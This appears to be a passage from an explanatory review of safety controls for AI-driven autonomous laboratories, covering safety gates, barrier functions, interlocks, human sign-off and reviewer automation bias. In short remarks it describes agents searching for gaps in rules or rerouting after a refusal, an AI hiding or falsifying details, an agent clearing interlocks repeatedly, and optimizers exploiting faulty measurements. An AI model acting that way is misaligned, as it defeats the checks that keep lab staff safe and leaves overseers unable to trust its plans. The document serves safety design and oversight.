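The remaining 12% combines missed hazards with false alarms. The system missed about 3% of possible collapses but raised a false alarm for 17% of people who were fine. It missed 14% of people without coats. The posture check took 12 seconds per image, so a camera watching one healthy person for eight hours would make 2,400 checks and raise about 400 false alarms, which staff would soon ignore. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce the number, but the model may repeat its mistake while the person stays in the same position.

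By comparison, a safety-rated stop may have a dangerous failure less than once in a million hours. The 88% also excludes fire detection, which relies on the infrared cameras. The cameras monitor fixed spots, so they could miss a battery that overheats while the robot is crossing the room.

The 95% figure is how often the models chose suitable positions for the robots when the prompt listed only positions outside safety perimeters that the researchers had defined around people and hazards. The best model in each setting succeeded in nine or ten trials out of ten. Without any list, the models succeeded in two to six out of ten, and some of their answers put robots close to the danger. Much of the safety therefore came from the filtered list. Ten trials are also very few. A system with a 26% failure rate would still succeed in all ten about 5% of the time.

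The stop for a missing coat followed a fixed rule and worked every time the model detected that a coat was missing. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues conclude that the models could alert people but are not yet trustworthy enough to make safety decisions on their own. They intend Chemist Eye to supplement fire alarms and emergency shutoffs, and note that a solvent fire can spread before the robots have time to move. The two main models were small and could run without an internet connection. Larger models from 2026 would probably make fewer mistakes, but showing this would take far more than ten trials.

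### What to report about unattended robots

Under the ADePT framework, developers should report the error rate of each step, how much results vary within and between runs, how the robot failed and whether it recovered, and the full record of data and protocols. The framework does not give rates of dropped vessels or spills for the systems it covers.

The error rate per step matters because unattended runs are long. AutoDNA's week-long run took 9,365 hardware steps. If one step in 10,000 dropped a vessel, the chance of at least one drop in a run that long would be 61%. At one in a million, it would be 0.9%. Changes in the error rate during a run can reveal wear, such as gripper pads that lose their hold after several thousand vials.

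How a robot handles failures can matter more for safety than how often it fails. A robot that detects a dropped vial and stops may be safer than one that drops half as many vials but keeps pipetting into the empty space. The ADePT survey found that most systems running long, multi-step procedures need a person's help to recover from a failure. The same paper suggests that in laboratories staffed only by robots, limits on exposure to hazardous substances might change and protective equipment might become less necessary. Any such change would have to account for people who enter to clean up broken glass.

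## Software and hardware checks before and during a run

Laboratories can stop many bad commands, such as those that would make a robot drop a vial or overheat a flask, by placing checks between the plan and the machine. A check that must pass before a command reaches the hardware is called a safety gate. Other checks run during the experiment.

| Check | What it compares | What it would stop |
|---|---|---|
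| Format | The command with the instrument's list of valid commands | "Heat to warm" instead of a temperature |
| Resources | The command with what is in stock and in use | Heating on a hotplate that another run has reserved |
| Chemical and volume rules | The command with written limits | Adding 12 millilitres to a 10-millilitre vial |
| Simulation | The predicted course of the run with the limits | An arm movement that would hit an open lid |
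| Runtime monitor | Sensor readings with the prediction | A vial that warms five times as fast as expected |
| Interlock | One physical reading with a fixed limit | A heating block that passes its cut-out temperature |

The checks that run before the hardware moves depend on the laboratory's records. If a technician has swapped two bottles, a command to add water can pass every check and deliver acid.

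*LabEvolver* (2026) combines several checks in one gate, which tests each action just before a robot carries it out. The action must be well formed, fit the current stage of the experiment and be physically possible. For example, the gate stops the robot from picking up a pH meter while its arm still holds a test tube. The gate logs the reason for each rejection, and the agent uses the log to revise its plan. This saves time, but an agent that keeps revising until a plan passes may find gaps in the rules.

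### Turning written rules into checks

Most laboratory safety rules are sentences in manuals. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to turn such sentences into checks that a robot's controller can run. One of their examples is a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach. The model identifies the rule's type and severity, the two substances, the actions it covers (pouring, transferring and mixing), the condition to test (the receiving container must not already hold the other substance) and the response (blocking the action). A conventional program turns this information into a monitor, which compares each proposed action with the current contents of the containers.

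The researchers replayed 100 simulated scenarios, 70 of them unsafe, with monitors from three sources.

| Source of the monitors | Unsafe scenarios caught (of 70) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword patterns | 34 | 9 |
| Trained language model | 41 | 7 |
| Rules that people had translated | 54 | 4 |

Even with rules translated by people, the system missed 16 unsafe scenarios because it had no suitable type of monitor for them. For example, it could keep bleach away from acid, but it had no monitor for reaction heat and so could not track a vial that was heating itself. The scores were also slightly inflated, since a robot without any monitors was counted as making 7 catches.

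*LabGuard* reports in its abstract that unsafe events fell from 39.5% to 23.8%. Both figures come from runs with monitors, but in the runs with the higher figure, an untrained version of the model had translated the rules. The fall therefore measures the benefit of better translation, not of having monitors at all. The safety layer logged these events itself, so it may have missed hazards for which it had no monitor.

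### Rehearsing the run in a digital twin

A digital twin is a simulation of the laboratory that software keeps up to date with the real one. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, a twin that Google built for a Hamilton liquid-handling robot and the instruments around it. Before each block of commands, VERID copies the twin's current state and runs the commands on the copy. It rejects the block if, for example, a well would overflow, the tips would run out or a lid would be in the way. It repeats the check against the latest state when the agent sends the block to the robot.

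In one test, an agent running on a preview version of Gemini 4 Argon planned to lower eight pipette tips into a trough of dye. The twin rejected the move because the tips spanned at least 72.0 millimetres and the trough was 71.2 millimetres long. The agent mixed the dye with seven tips instead, which caused an error that the twin did not model. Mixing left a film of concentrated dye inside the seven tips. The film washed out into the wells and added about 4.9 microlitres to each intended 12, or 41% too much. The eighth tip seemed faulty because it alone had delivered the right amount. The agent found the cause by repeating the mixing with a different tip left dry.

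In another test, dense dye stayed at the bottom of the wells, so each step of a dilution series weakened three of the four dyes by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5 instead of 2. An operator found the cause by watching side-view video of the wells. At 1.45 per step, 11 steps would dilute the dye about 60 times instead of 2,048 times, leaving the last well about 34 times as concentrated as a record based only on volumes would show. With a toxic or reactive compound, every later check on that well would use the wrong concentration.

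VERID also has rules against dangerous mixtures, but Delley and colleagues used only food dyes and water, so their results do not show whether those rules work.

A cheap physical copy of the laboratory can reveal errors that a simulation misses. Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues (2024), in *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs*, used a simulation and a simple testbed to enforce safety rules. They wanted to prevent mistakes such as a wrong target position that sends an arm into an expensive instrument. Systopia's *Robotic Arm Testbed*, from the University of British Columbia, describes a small laboratory with cheaper, less precise arms and devices, where researchers can run possibly unsafe programs first. In one workflow, an arm opens the door of a dosing device, puts a vial inside and closes the door. A collision there costs little, but because the arms differ in precision,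 a path that clears an obstacle by two millimetres on one might hit it on the other.

### Writing the limits as inequalities

A simulation can detect a violation only if somebody has defined one. *Safe-SDL* does this by writing the operational design domain as a set of inequalities. The state of the laboratory, *x*, is a list of numbers that includes temperatures, pressures, positions and quantities. Each limit becomes a function *c*<sub>i</sub>, and the laboratory is within its domain when

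*c*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) ≤ 0 for every limit *i*

Suppose a vial has a temperature limit of 80 °C and a volume limit of 8 millilitres. The functions are *T* − 80 and *V* − 8. At 70 °C and 6 millilitres they equal −10 and −2, so the vial is within its domain. For the professors' 100-milligram limit at Texas Tech, the function would be *m* − 100, where *m* is the mass in milligrams, and the 10-gram batch would have given a value of 9,900. A rule about mixtures can use a function that equals 1 if a container holds both acid and bleach, and 0 otherwise.

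These inequalities describe a single moment. A vial at 79 °C passes the temperature test, but if it is warming by 5 °C a minute, it will fail 12 seconds later.

### Reducing a command to a safe size

For this reason, *Safe-SDL* adds a control barrier function, which limits how fast a system may approach the edge of its safe region. The function *h*(*x*) is positive inside the region, zero at the edge and negative outside. For the vial, *h* = 80 − *T*, the number of degrees left before the limit. In its common form, the rule is

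d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*

where γ is a rate constant that the designers choose. For the vial, this means that the temperature may rise by at most γ(80 − *T*) per minute.

At 70 °C, with γ = 0.1 per minute, the highest permitted rate is 0.1 × 10, or 1 °C per minute. If the planner requests 3 °C per minute, a program looks for the permitted rate *u* that is closest to the request:

minimise (*u* − 3)² subject to *u* ≤ 1

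The answer is 1, so the heater receives a command for 1 °C per minute. A request for 0.5 would pass unchanged. Problems like this, where a squared quantity is minimised within linear limits, are called quadratic programs. A computer can solve a small one many times a second, even with several limits and controls.

The permitted rate falls to 0.5 °C per minute at 75 °C and 0.1 at 79 °C. The vial reaches about 78.6 °C after 20 minutes and never crosses 80 °C. A larger γ allows a faster approach, but heating must then slow more abruptly. With γ = 0.5, the request for 3 °C per minute would pass unchanged until the vial reached 74 °C.

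### When the model omits the reaction's heat

The program calculates how fast the vial will warm from a model, which *Safe-SDL* writes as

d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*

Here *f*(*x*) is what the system does without any command, and *g*(*x*)*u* is the effect of the command. The example so far assumes that *f* is zero, so only the heater warms the vial.

Now suppose that a reaction in the vial releases enough heat to warm it by 4 °C per minute, and the model omits this. The program still allows the heater 1 °C per minute, so the vial warms by 5. The program reduces the heater's share as the temperature rises, but the real temperature follows

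d*T*/d*t* = 0.1(80 − *T*) + 4, so *T* = 120 − 50e<sup>−0.1*t*</sup>

The vial crosses 80 °C after about 2.2 minutes. Switching the heater off at the start would have delayed this only to 2.5 minutes. A real reaction would probably cross sooner, since it speeds up as it warms.

With the correct model, the condition at 70 °C becomes *u* + 4 ≤ 1, so the equipment would have to cool the vial by at least 3 °C per minute. An ordinary hotplate cannot do this, so no available command satisfies the condition. The mathematical guarantee applies only if a safe command always exists. For this reaction, protection has to come earlier, from a limit on how much reactant the robot adds at once.

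A runtime monitor could detect the error by comparing the measured temperature with the predicted one. The two would differ by 1 °C after about 15 seconds, leaving roughly two minutes to act. This helps only if the laboratory can cool the vial or stop the reaction within that time.

### Treating an experiment step as a transaction

Conditions can change between a check and the action it approves, for example if another program adds a reagent to the same vial. *Safe-SDL* borrows a remedy from databases, where a transaction either finishes completely or changes nothing. A request to heat the vial to 78 °C would go through these phases:

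1. **Create.** The planner submits the request and its reasons, and the system logs them.
2. **Read.** The system reserves the heater and the vial so that no other process can use them, and records the current sensor readings.
3. **Undergo simulation.** The digital twin simulates the whole heating period, because a vial that ends at 78 °C may have reached 85 °C on the way.
4. **Test.** Software compares the simulated path with the inequalities and the barrier function, allowing for uncertainty in the model.
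5. **Do.** The heater starts, and the system aborts if the readings differ too much from the prediction.
6. **Confirm.** Sensors verify that the vial has reached 78 °C, and the system releases the heater and vial.

*Safe-SDL* abbreviates the first five phases to CRUTD. *UniLabOS* (2025), which describes an operating system for autonomous laboratories, uses the same letters for create, read, update, transfer and delete.

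If any phase fails, *Safe-SDL* aborts the transaction and returns to the earlier state. But a laboratory cannot separate two liquids that have already reacted, so someone has to decide beforehand what a safe stop means for each step. For a vial of reacting liquids, it probably means switching off the heater and any reagent feed while the stirrer and cooling keep running.

The simulation and the barrier function may also share a mistake. If both use a model that leaves out the heat the reaction releases, the request passes the simulation and the test, and the barrier function then allows the heating. Several checks that rely on the same model give much less protection than the same number of independent checks.

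### Optimizers with built-in limits

An optimizer can apply safety limits when it chooses an experiment, instead of proposing dangerous ones for a later check to reject. This is simplest when researchers know the limits in advance, as in *Bayesian optimization with known experimental and design constraints for chemistry applications* (2022). The optimizer can then exclude every setting that breaks a limit and pick the best of the rest. For example, if cooling fails, the 100-kilojoule reaction in the section on runaways warms its mixture by about 56 °C for each mole per litre of reactant. If researchers cap the temperature after a cooling failure at 180 °C, the optimizer may choose up to 2.1 moles per litre at 60 °C, but only 1.6 at 90 °C.

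Other limits become clear only through experiments, such as the settings at which a new reaction builds up too much pressure in a sealed vial. The optimizer can then fit a second statistical model that predicts the pressure μ and its uncertainty σ. Constrained Bayesian optimization often only ranks settings lower if they will probably break the limit, so it may still try some of them and learn from the failures. That is acceptable if a failure means a poor crystal, but not if it means a burst vial. Safe Bayesian optimization allows a setting only if a pessimistic prediction, such as μ + 2σ, is within the limit.

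Suppose the pressure limit is 5 bar, and the optimizer can run an experiment only if the pessimistic prediction (the predicted pressure plus 2σ) is below that limit. At 70 °C the model predicts 3.5 bar with σ = 0.4, so the pessimistic prediction is 4.3 bar and the optimizer can run the experiment. At 80 °C it predicts 4.2 bar with σ = 0.8, which gives 5.8 bar, so the optimizer cannot run it. The run at 70 °C might reduce σ at 80 °C to 0.3. If the predicted pressure at 80 °C stays the same, the pessimistic prediction falls to 4.8 bar and the optimizer can try that temperature. The search therefore expands gradually from settings that have already proved safe.

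To use this method, researchers need at least one setting known to be safe and a sensor for the quantity that causes the harm. Results from a vial do not carry over to a larger flask. For chemistry, the most doubtful assumption is that the measured quantity changes smoothly between settings. The small vessel in the section on runaways cooled down when it started at 60, 70 or 80 °C, but ran away above 90 °C. From the three mild results, the model could predict another mild result at 92 °C with little uncertainty, and the optimizer would approve the run.

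Even if the assumptions hold and errors are normally distributed, a setting exactly at the 2σ boundary has about a 2.3% chance of exceeding the limit. If the errors are independent, ten such settings have a 21% chance of exceeding it at least once. Researchers can reduce this risk with a larger multiple of σ, but the search then expands more slowly.

### What developers have tested on real equipment

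| Source | Check | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Delley and colleagues | Simulation before each block of commands | Real liquid-handling robot, with dyes and water |
| *UniLabOS* | Collision and volume checks, response to a sensor | Four real laboratory set-ups |
| *Safe-ROS* (2025) | Separate system that stops a robot | Simulation and laboratory tests of a mobile inspection robot |
| Yang and colleagues | Monitors made from written rules | Simulation only |
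| *Safe-SDL* | Inequalities, barrier function and transaction | No experiments of its own |

In one of the four demonstrations in *UniLabOS*, a real machine responded to a reading that indicated danger to the equipment rather than to people. The system ran an electrolyser, which splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, at a constant current of 1,500 milliamps. When dissolved solids in the water rose to 1,965 parts per million, which could damage the catalyst, a computer switched the electrolyser to a constant 1.82 volts. This reduced the current to about 690 milliamps until the water quality recovered. In another demonstration, the team disconnected a battery-assembly station from the network. The scheduler paused the tasks that depended on it, while a separate station continued mixing electrolytes.

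*UniLabOS* claims that its checks keep the hardware safe even when an agent's plan is wrong, but it leaves measuring the agents' reliability to future work. Its four demonstrations show that the system can run equipment, but they don't measure what share of dangerous commands it would stop. *Safe-SDL* calls its example of a prevented runaway a documented case and links it to UniLabOS, but none of the UniLabOS demonstrations involves a runaway. *Safe-SDL* also lists incidents in autonomous laboratories, such as overheating and robot collisions, without saying where or how often they happened.

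*Safe-ROS* has stronger evidence for a narrower function. One system controls a mobile robot that inspects a nuclear site, while a separate safety system stops the robot if it comes too close to an obstacle. The researchers proved mathematically that the safety program meets this requirement, then tested it in simulation and in a laboratory. The proof covers the program's decisions but not every sensor that supplies its data, so the program cannot respond to a glass beaker that a scanner does not detect.

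### Why an interlock should not depend on the planner

An interlock can be simple. A thermal cut-out on a hotplate has its own temperature sensor and opens the heater's power circuit at a set temperature, such as 85 °C. It works without a language model, a digital twin or a network connection, so an error in any of them cannot disable it.

Suppose the planning and control software overheats a vial in 1 run in 100, and the cut-out fails 1 time in 100 when it is needed. If the failures are independent, the vial overheats unchecked in 1 run in 10,000. But if they share a thermometer that sticks at a low reading in 1 run in 1,000, that fault alone could cause unchecked overheating ten times as often. An independent interlock therefore needs its own sensor as well as its own circuit.

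*Safe-SDL* recommends running the barrier function on dedicated hardware, separate from the planning software. This protects it from software crashes and bad commands, but not from a wrong model of the reaction. A cut-out with a fixed temperature limit does not use a model. The two can work together, with the barrier function slowing the heating near 80 °C and the cut-out switching the heater off at 85 °C.

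Some protection needs no electronics. A rupture disc bursts at a set pressure and releases the gas, which should go to a safe vent. Designers can also limit the energy available. For example, a 30-watt heater cannot warm a litre of solvent by more than 1 °C per minute if that litre takes 1.8 kilojoules to warm by one degree, whatever the software setting. *Safe-SDL* recommends built-in limits like these for processes too fast for people to supervise, such as a heating method that passes 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds.

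An interlock can also cause harm if it cuts the wrong circuit, because switching off all the power to an overheating reaction would stop the cooling too. Ideally, the cooling has a backup power supply. Technicians need to test the cut-out regularly, because a broken one looks normal until a vial overheats.

The planning software should not be able to reset an interlock. If it could, an agent might keep clearing the fault and resending the same command all night. A reset switch on the equipment would make someone look at the vial before clearing the fault.

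## Where people approve the work and what they catch

An interlock that only a person can reset brings someone to the equipment after a fault. Laboratories can also involve people before a fault occurs by setting sign-off points, where a named person must approve the work before it continues. An autonomous experiment has at least eight stages where a laboratory could set one.

| Sign-off point | What a reviewer can judge | What a reviewer cannot know yet |
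|---|---|---|
| Goal | Whether the product is dangerous, and whether the score rewards dangerous conditions | Which experiments the software will choose |
| Search space | The worst combination of reagents, amounts and temperatures | How untested mixtures behave |
| Protocol | Wrong amounts, missing steps, incompatible chemicals | Whether the code follows the protocol |
| Code | Whether volumes, positions and waiting times match the protocol | Whether each bottle holds what its label states |
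| First physical run | Heat, gas, spills, misplaced vessels | Faults that appear once in a thousand runs |
| Anomaly | Whether to stop, repair or continue | Often, the cause |
| Scale-up | Whether the vessel can lose enough heat, and how badly the quantity could hurt someone | How a batch of that size behaves |
| Disposal | Which leftovers may share a container | What the robot put there, unless it kept a record |

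Approval at one point does not cover the others. At Texas Tech the professors wanted the compound made, but the danger came from the size of the batch. Reviewers also need different skills at each point. A chemist who would spot a missing cooling step may not be able to read robot code, and a programmer who would spot a wrong well number may not know that the liquid gives off toxic vapour.

### Approving every plan or only the limits

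Tobias and Wahab want people who understand the experiment to approve all plans and executable code, and to take responsibility for the result. The system should then lock the approved plans and code so that nothing can alter them. A supervisor should be able to pause or end any run, for instance if the AI system seems to be hiding or falsifying details. Tobias and Wahab argue that AI is not yet trustworthy enough to be in charge of safety, and that a single prominent accident could hold back the field.

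Locking is hard to combine with a closed loop because the plan for the second round depends on the results of the first, so it does not exist when the reviewer approves the first. The reviewer must either approve each round or approve something more general than a plan. The conflict is sharpest at Level 5 of the autonomy scale, where people only set goals and receive results. In March 2026, Tobias told Pharmaceutical Technology that some developers may be approaching that level.

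A team in Toronto tested the more general kind of approval in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*. The agent drafted limits for a series of measurements on one instrument, including the objective, method, number of injections and samples it could use. A researcher approved these limits once and separately switched on the agent's permission to act. After that, the agent submitted measurements without asking. Software checks refused or deferred 12 of its 465 tool calls, mostly for housekeeping reasons such as queuing a sample twice. One refusal stopped an injection the agent had requested before the researcher gave permission. The longest stretch without a message from the researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results.

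The test also showed that the team could change approved limits without going through the approval step. About 20 minutes after approving the limits, the researcher decided to measure every sample and raise the maximum from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend the limits, so the team wrote the new number directly into the record. The campaign used only 20 injections, so it never exceeded the original maximum, but someone could change a temperature limit the same way. The team also never tried the emergency stop during the campaign.

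The choice between setting limits in advance and having a person review each run depends on whether people can foresee the dangerous cases. If they can, a limit protects every run, at any hour, without relying on a reviewer's alertness. If the robot makes a new compound each time, a hazard may appear that no limit covers, so someone has to review the individual run.

An experiment with software agents gives some reason to doubt limits that people write in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) randomly assigned participants to different ways of controlling an agent. In the initial sample, policies written beforehand blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approving actions one at a time, though only 16 people were in the policy group and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 40 points. People who approved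 actions individually still allowed 40% of the overreaching actions. Laboratory limits such as a maximum temperature are easier to state and enforce than a policy for a general software assistant, so the experiment probably understates how well laboratory limits work. But the results suggest that neither approach is enough alone.

### The reviewer's workload

According to OpenAI, the GPT-5 project at Ginkgo tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures on 580 plates over six rounds. How long they take to review depends heavily on what the reviewer reads.

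| What the reviewer reads | Number | Assumed time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reaction | 36,000 | 1 minute | 600 hours |
| Every plate | 580 | 10 minutes | 97 hours |
| Every round | 6 | 2 hours | 12 hours |

Six hundred hours of reading near-identical recipes is 15 working weeks, or about 23 hours a week over the project's six months. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues give lower counts of 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates, which would still take 492 hours to read at a minute per mixture.

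Reviewers would find nothing in most of that reading, because each reaction was 20 microlitres and drew on the same list of reagents. The hazard changes mainly when somebody adds a reagent. GPT-5 suggested more than 20 new ones during the project, and the team bought those that were commercially available. Spending an hour reviewing the hazards of each suggested reagent would have taken about 20 hours in total and covered every later reaction that used those reagents.

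### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

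| Radiologists | Rated correctly with a right suggestion (%) | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The gap doesn't measure harm alone, since correct suggestions probably raised the figures in the middle column.

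The study closest to laboratory work found a smaller effect. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI estimates. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one after bad advice. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

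People with less training may be more easily misled by AI errors. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people interpreting medical images, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8% overall and by 9.6% among students. This may matter for autonomous laboratories because graduate students often look after them.

People also commonly reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Participants followed wrong advice in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than that. In a laboratory, rejecting a safe protocol only wastes time, whereas approving a dangerous one can injure somebody. But a reviewer who keeps blocking good experiments gives managers a reason to drop the review.

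Part of the bias seems to come from the effort of correcting the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra work. Approving a protocol usually takes one click, while rejecting it means explaining why and waiting for a new version.

A related problem is alarm fatigue, in which people who receive many harmless alarms stop paying attention to them. The posture check in Chemist Eye would raise about 400 false alarms in eight hours. Most evidence on how people respond to so many alerts comes from software agents that ask permission to act. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking,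 and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect. A laboratory prompt that reads "transfer 400 microlitres from A3 to B7" has the same fault if A3 holds acid and B7 holds bleach.

A long record of approvals is weak evidence that the plans were good. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes data from Anthropic in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often than less experienced users but also interrupted the agent more often, so they were not simply careless.

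None of these experiments involved someone approving a chemical protocol, so their percentages should not be applied to protocol review. Several differences suggest that this task is harder. The pathologists had already formed their own estimates, whereas a reviewer rarely writes a protocol before reading the agent's. A protocol has many steps, and an omission is harder to see than a wrong number. Dangerous errors are also presumably much rarer than the 30% of bad suggestions in the mammogram test, which gives a reviewer less reason to stay alert. But a reviewer can take an hour over a plan and use a calculator or a compatibility table. The direction of the effect probably still applies, because it appeared among specialists, students and members of the public.

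### Nights, alerts and remote repairs

At the A-Lab in Berkeley, a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty container of raw material halts the work. If this happens at night, a sleeping graduate student gets an email and a Slack message, and can log in from bed, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem (Sisson 2026, *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*).

A student woken by a fault alert has to decide whether the fault is harmless, and may be tempted to restart the laboratory just to get back to sleep. The laboratory could make that decision easier by listing in advance which faults someone may clear remotely. A jammed rack of sealed vials might be on the list, while a spill of unidentified liquid would keep the laboratory halted until someone inspected it.

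*Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero et al., 2026) describes a more capable remote repair system built at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The operator steers a robot arm with a 3D mouse while watching live video from a camera on its wrist. The researchers staged three faults: a vial transfer that stopped halfway, a missing vial holder and a dropped vial. Operators tended to finish faster when one control moved the arm and separate keys tilted it. In another task, they took more risks without a reference path to follow. These were small exploratory studies, and the researchers note that current laboratories often lack such recovery tools. Remote repair keeps people away from broken glass and vapour, but a wrist camera shows only the area around the gripper, so an operator could retrieve a vial and not notice that the arm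 had dragged through a clear liquid on the way.

Laboratories rarely publish how often people step in. *Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching* (2023) proposes two measures: the longest time a run continues without human intervention, and the number of commands it completes in that time. Its best results were 8 hours and 12 minutes, and 387 commands. AutoDNA's 162.9-hour run lasted about 20 times as long. Both times come from the longest runs, so they leave out runs that failed early. Anyone deciding how many people to keep on call would learn more from the number of interventions per 1,000 commands, counted over every run, including abandoned ones.

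### The customer who is not in the room

Customers of a cloud laboratory cannot see the bench, so they are less likely to notice a mistake in time. Tobias and Wahab give the example of faulty AI-generated code that causes a cloud laboratory to mislabel or misload materials, which then react to form noxious products.

A chemist at the bench can switch off a heater within seconds of noticing a problem. A remote customer sees only the readings the laboratory sends, perhaps hours later. The customer isn't exposed to fumes, however, and a chemist who has gone home sees no more than the customer does. Having someone at the bench matters most during the first physical run, when nobody yet knows how the experiment normally behaves.

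The operator's staff can make up for some of this if the customer tells them what to expect. If an order lists the highest expected temperature, the colour at each stage and whether gas should appear, a technician who doesn't know the purpose of the experiment can still recognise a deviation. The technician also needs the authority to stop the run without the customer's consent. If the customer is a language model, a person should check the list first, because a model that overlooks a hazard in its protocol will probably leave it out of the list too.

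### Making review work

Tobias and Wahab ask developers to add visual symbols and short plain-language summaries to make approval easier. For the Texas Tech batch, a useful summary would have been: "This makes 10 grams of an explosive. The largest previous batch was 0.3 grams." Software should calculate those figures from the commands the machines will execute. If the model that wrote the protocol also writes the summary, it may describe a cooling step that isn't in the code.

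*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of people checking a computer agent's work. Participants missed small but important errors in a long list of the agent's steps. A new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

Reviewers can save time by reading only the differences from an approved protocol, but the comparison should be with the last version that had a full hazard review, not with the previous run. Otherwise, they could approve 49 successive increases of 10%, each of which looks trivial, and raise a quantity from 100 milligrams to more than 10 grams. Agents look for another route after a refusal, so the reviewer should also see the rejected version of a plan beside the new one.

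Checking a random sample of plates catches frequent errors but usually misses rare ones. At ten minutes per plate, a reviewer can check 30 of 580 plates in five hours. If 10% of the plates contain a mistake, the reviewer has about a 96% chance of finding at least one. If only one plate contains a dangerous mistake, the chance of finding it is 5%. Sampling can show whether the system is generally sound, but hazardous work needs a reviewer for every run.

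Review can increase with the hazard. Reviewers might need only to sample repeats that stay within approved limits and use harmless materials. A new reagent or operation would go to one qualified reviewer. Any experiment that could cause a runaway reaction, an explosion or an infection, and any increase in scale, would go to two people who judge it separately, and someone would watch the first run from a safe place. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026), which describes another system, adds that software gates do not replace institutional approval and on-site training.

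Before they open the agent's plan, reviewers of the riskiest work could also write down the largest amount and highest temperature they would accept. In a study of pathologists, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced final answers almost as much as the pathologists' own first estimates did. Without an estimate of their own, reviewers have only the agent's number to start from.

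Laboratories can measure how well reviewers catch errors by planting known ones, a method that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends for overseeing agents. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20 planted mistakes in January and 11 in June, the laboratory can see a decline that a log of approvals would not show. The planted protocols must never be able to reach the hardware, even if the reviewer approves them. The same paper suggests rotating reviewers between tasks, having them regularly do the work without AI, and choosing reviewers who do not benefit from approval. Warning reviewers that the AI can err may also help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, people classified simulated cell samples, and those with faulty AI advice got about a third of the misleading cases wrong, against 4% for people without AI. In a later phase, the error rate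 on such samples was 24% for people who had not been warned and 15% for those who had.

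## When the optimizer exploits the measurement

Reviewers check an agent's plans, but in a closed loop the next plan depends on an instrument's reading from the last experiment. An optimizer looks for the settings that give the highest reading. A reading can be high because the product is good or because the measurement is wrong, and the optimizer treats both cases alike. Any program that keeps the highest reading will do this, even without intent.

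*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that physical measurement makes closed-loop results trustworthy, because the loop discards a film that measures badly even if a model expected it to conduct electricity well. But measurement corrects only wrong predictions. If a film conducts badly but measures well, the loop keeps it and the optimizer makes more films like it. The survey also warns that a failure nobody measures goes undetected, however autonomous the platform is.

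### The best of a thousand readings

Suppose 1,000 recipes all have a true yield of 60%, and each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest of the 1,000 readings will be, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the true yield, or about 76%. The recipe with that reading looks 16 points better than it is, even though the instrument has no fault. This selection bias grows with the number of candidates.

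| Equally good candidates | Apparent gain of the best, one measurement each (points) | Apparent gain of the best, four measurements each (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 | 8.1 |
| 10,000 | 19.3 | 9.6 |

If the laboratory measures the winner again, the new reading will be 60% on average and the gain will disappear. The laboratory has to set the first reading aside, because averaging 76% and 60% gives 68%, which keeps half of the false gain.

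Real recipes differ in their true yields. If those yields have a standard deviation of τ and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of σ, then on average a share τ² / (τ² + σ²) of the winner's measured lead over the average recipe is real. When both are 5 points, the highest-scoring of 1,000 recipes measures about 23 points above average but is only about 11 points better. When τ is 10 and σ is still 5, 80% of the lead is real. The problem is therefore likely to get worse late in a campaign, when the optimizer is comparing recipes that are all about equally good.

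Measuring every recipe four times would take 3,000 extra experiments, while remeasuring only the top 20, four times each, would take 80. But if those 20 are equally good, the highest new average will still be 4.7 points too high, so the recipe that is finally chosen needs one more test before anyone reports its yield.

In the GPT-5 project at Ginkgo, Smith and colleagues report that early measurements of the same mixture varied by more than 40%. Correcting the stock solutions reduced the typical variation to 17%. With four replicates per mixture, the averages were still uncertain by about 8.5%. If all 7,502 mixtures tested in the first round were equally good, the one with the highest average would look about 32% better than it was. At 40% variation, it would look about 75% better.

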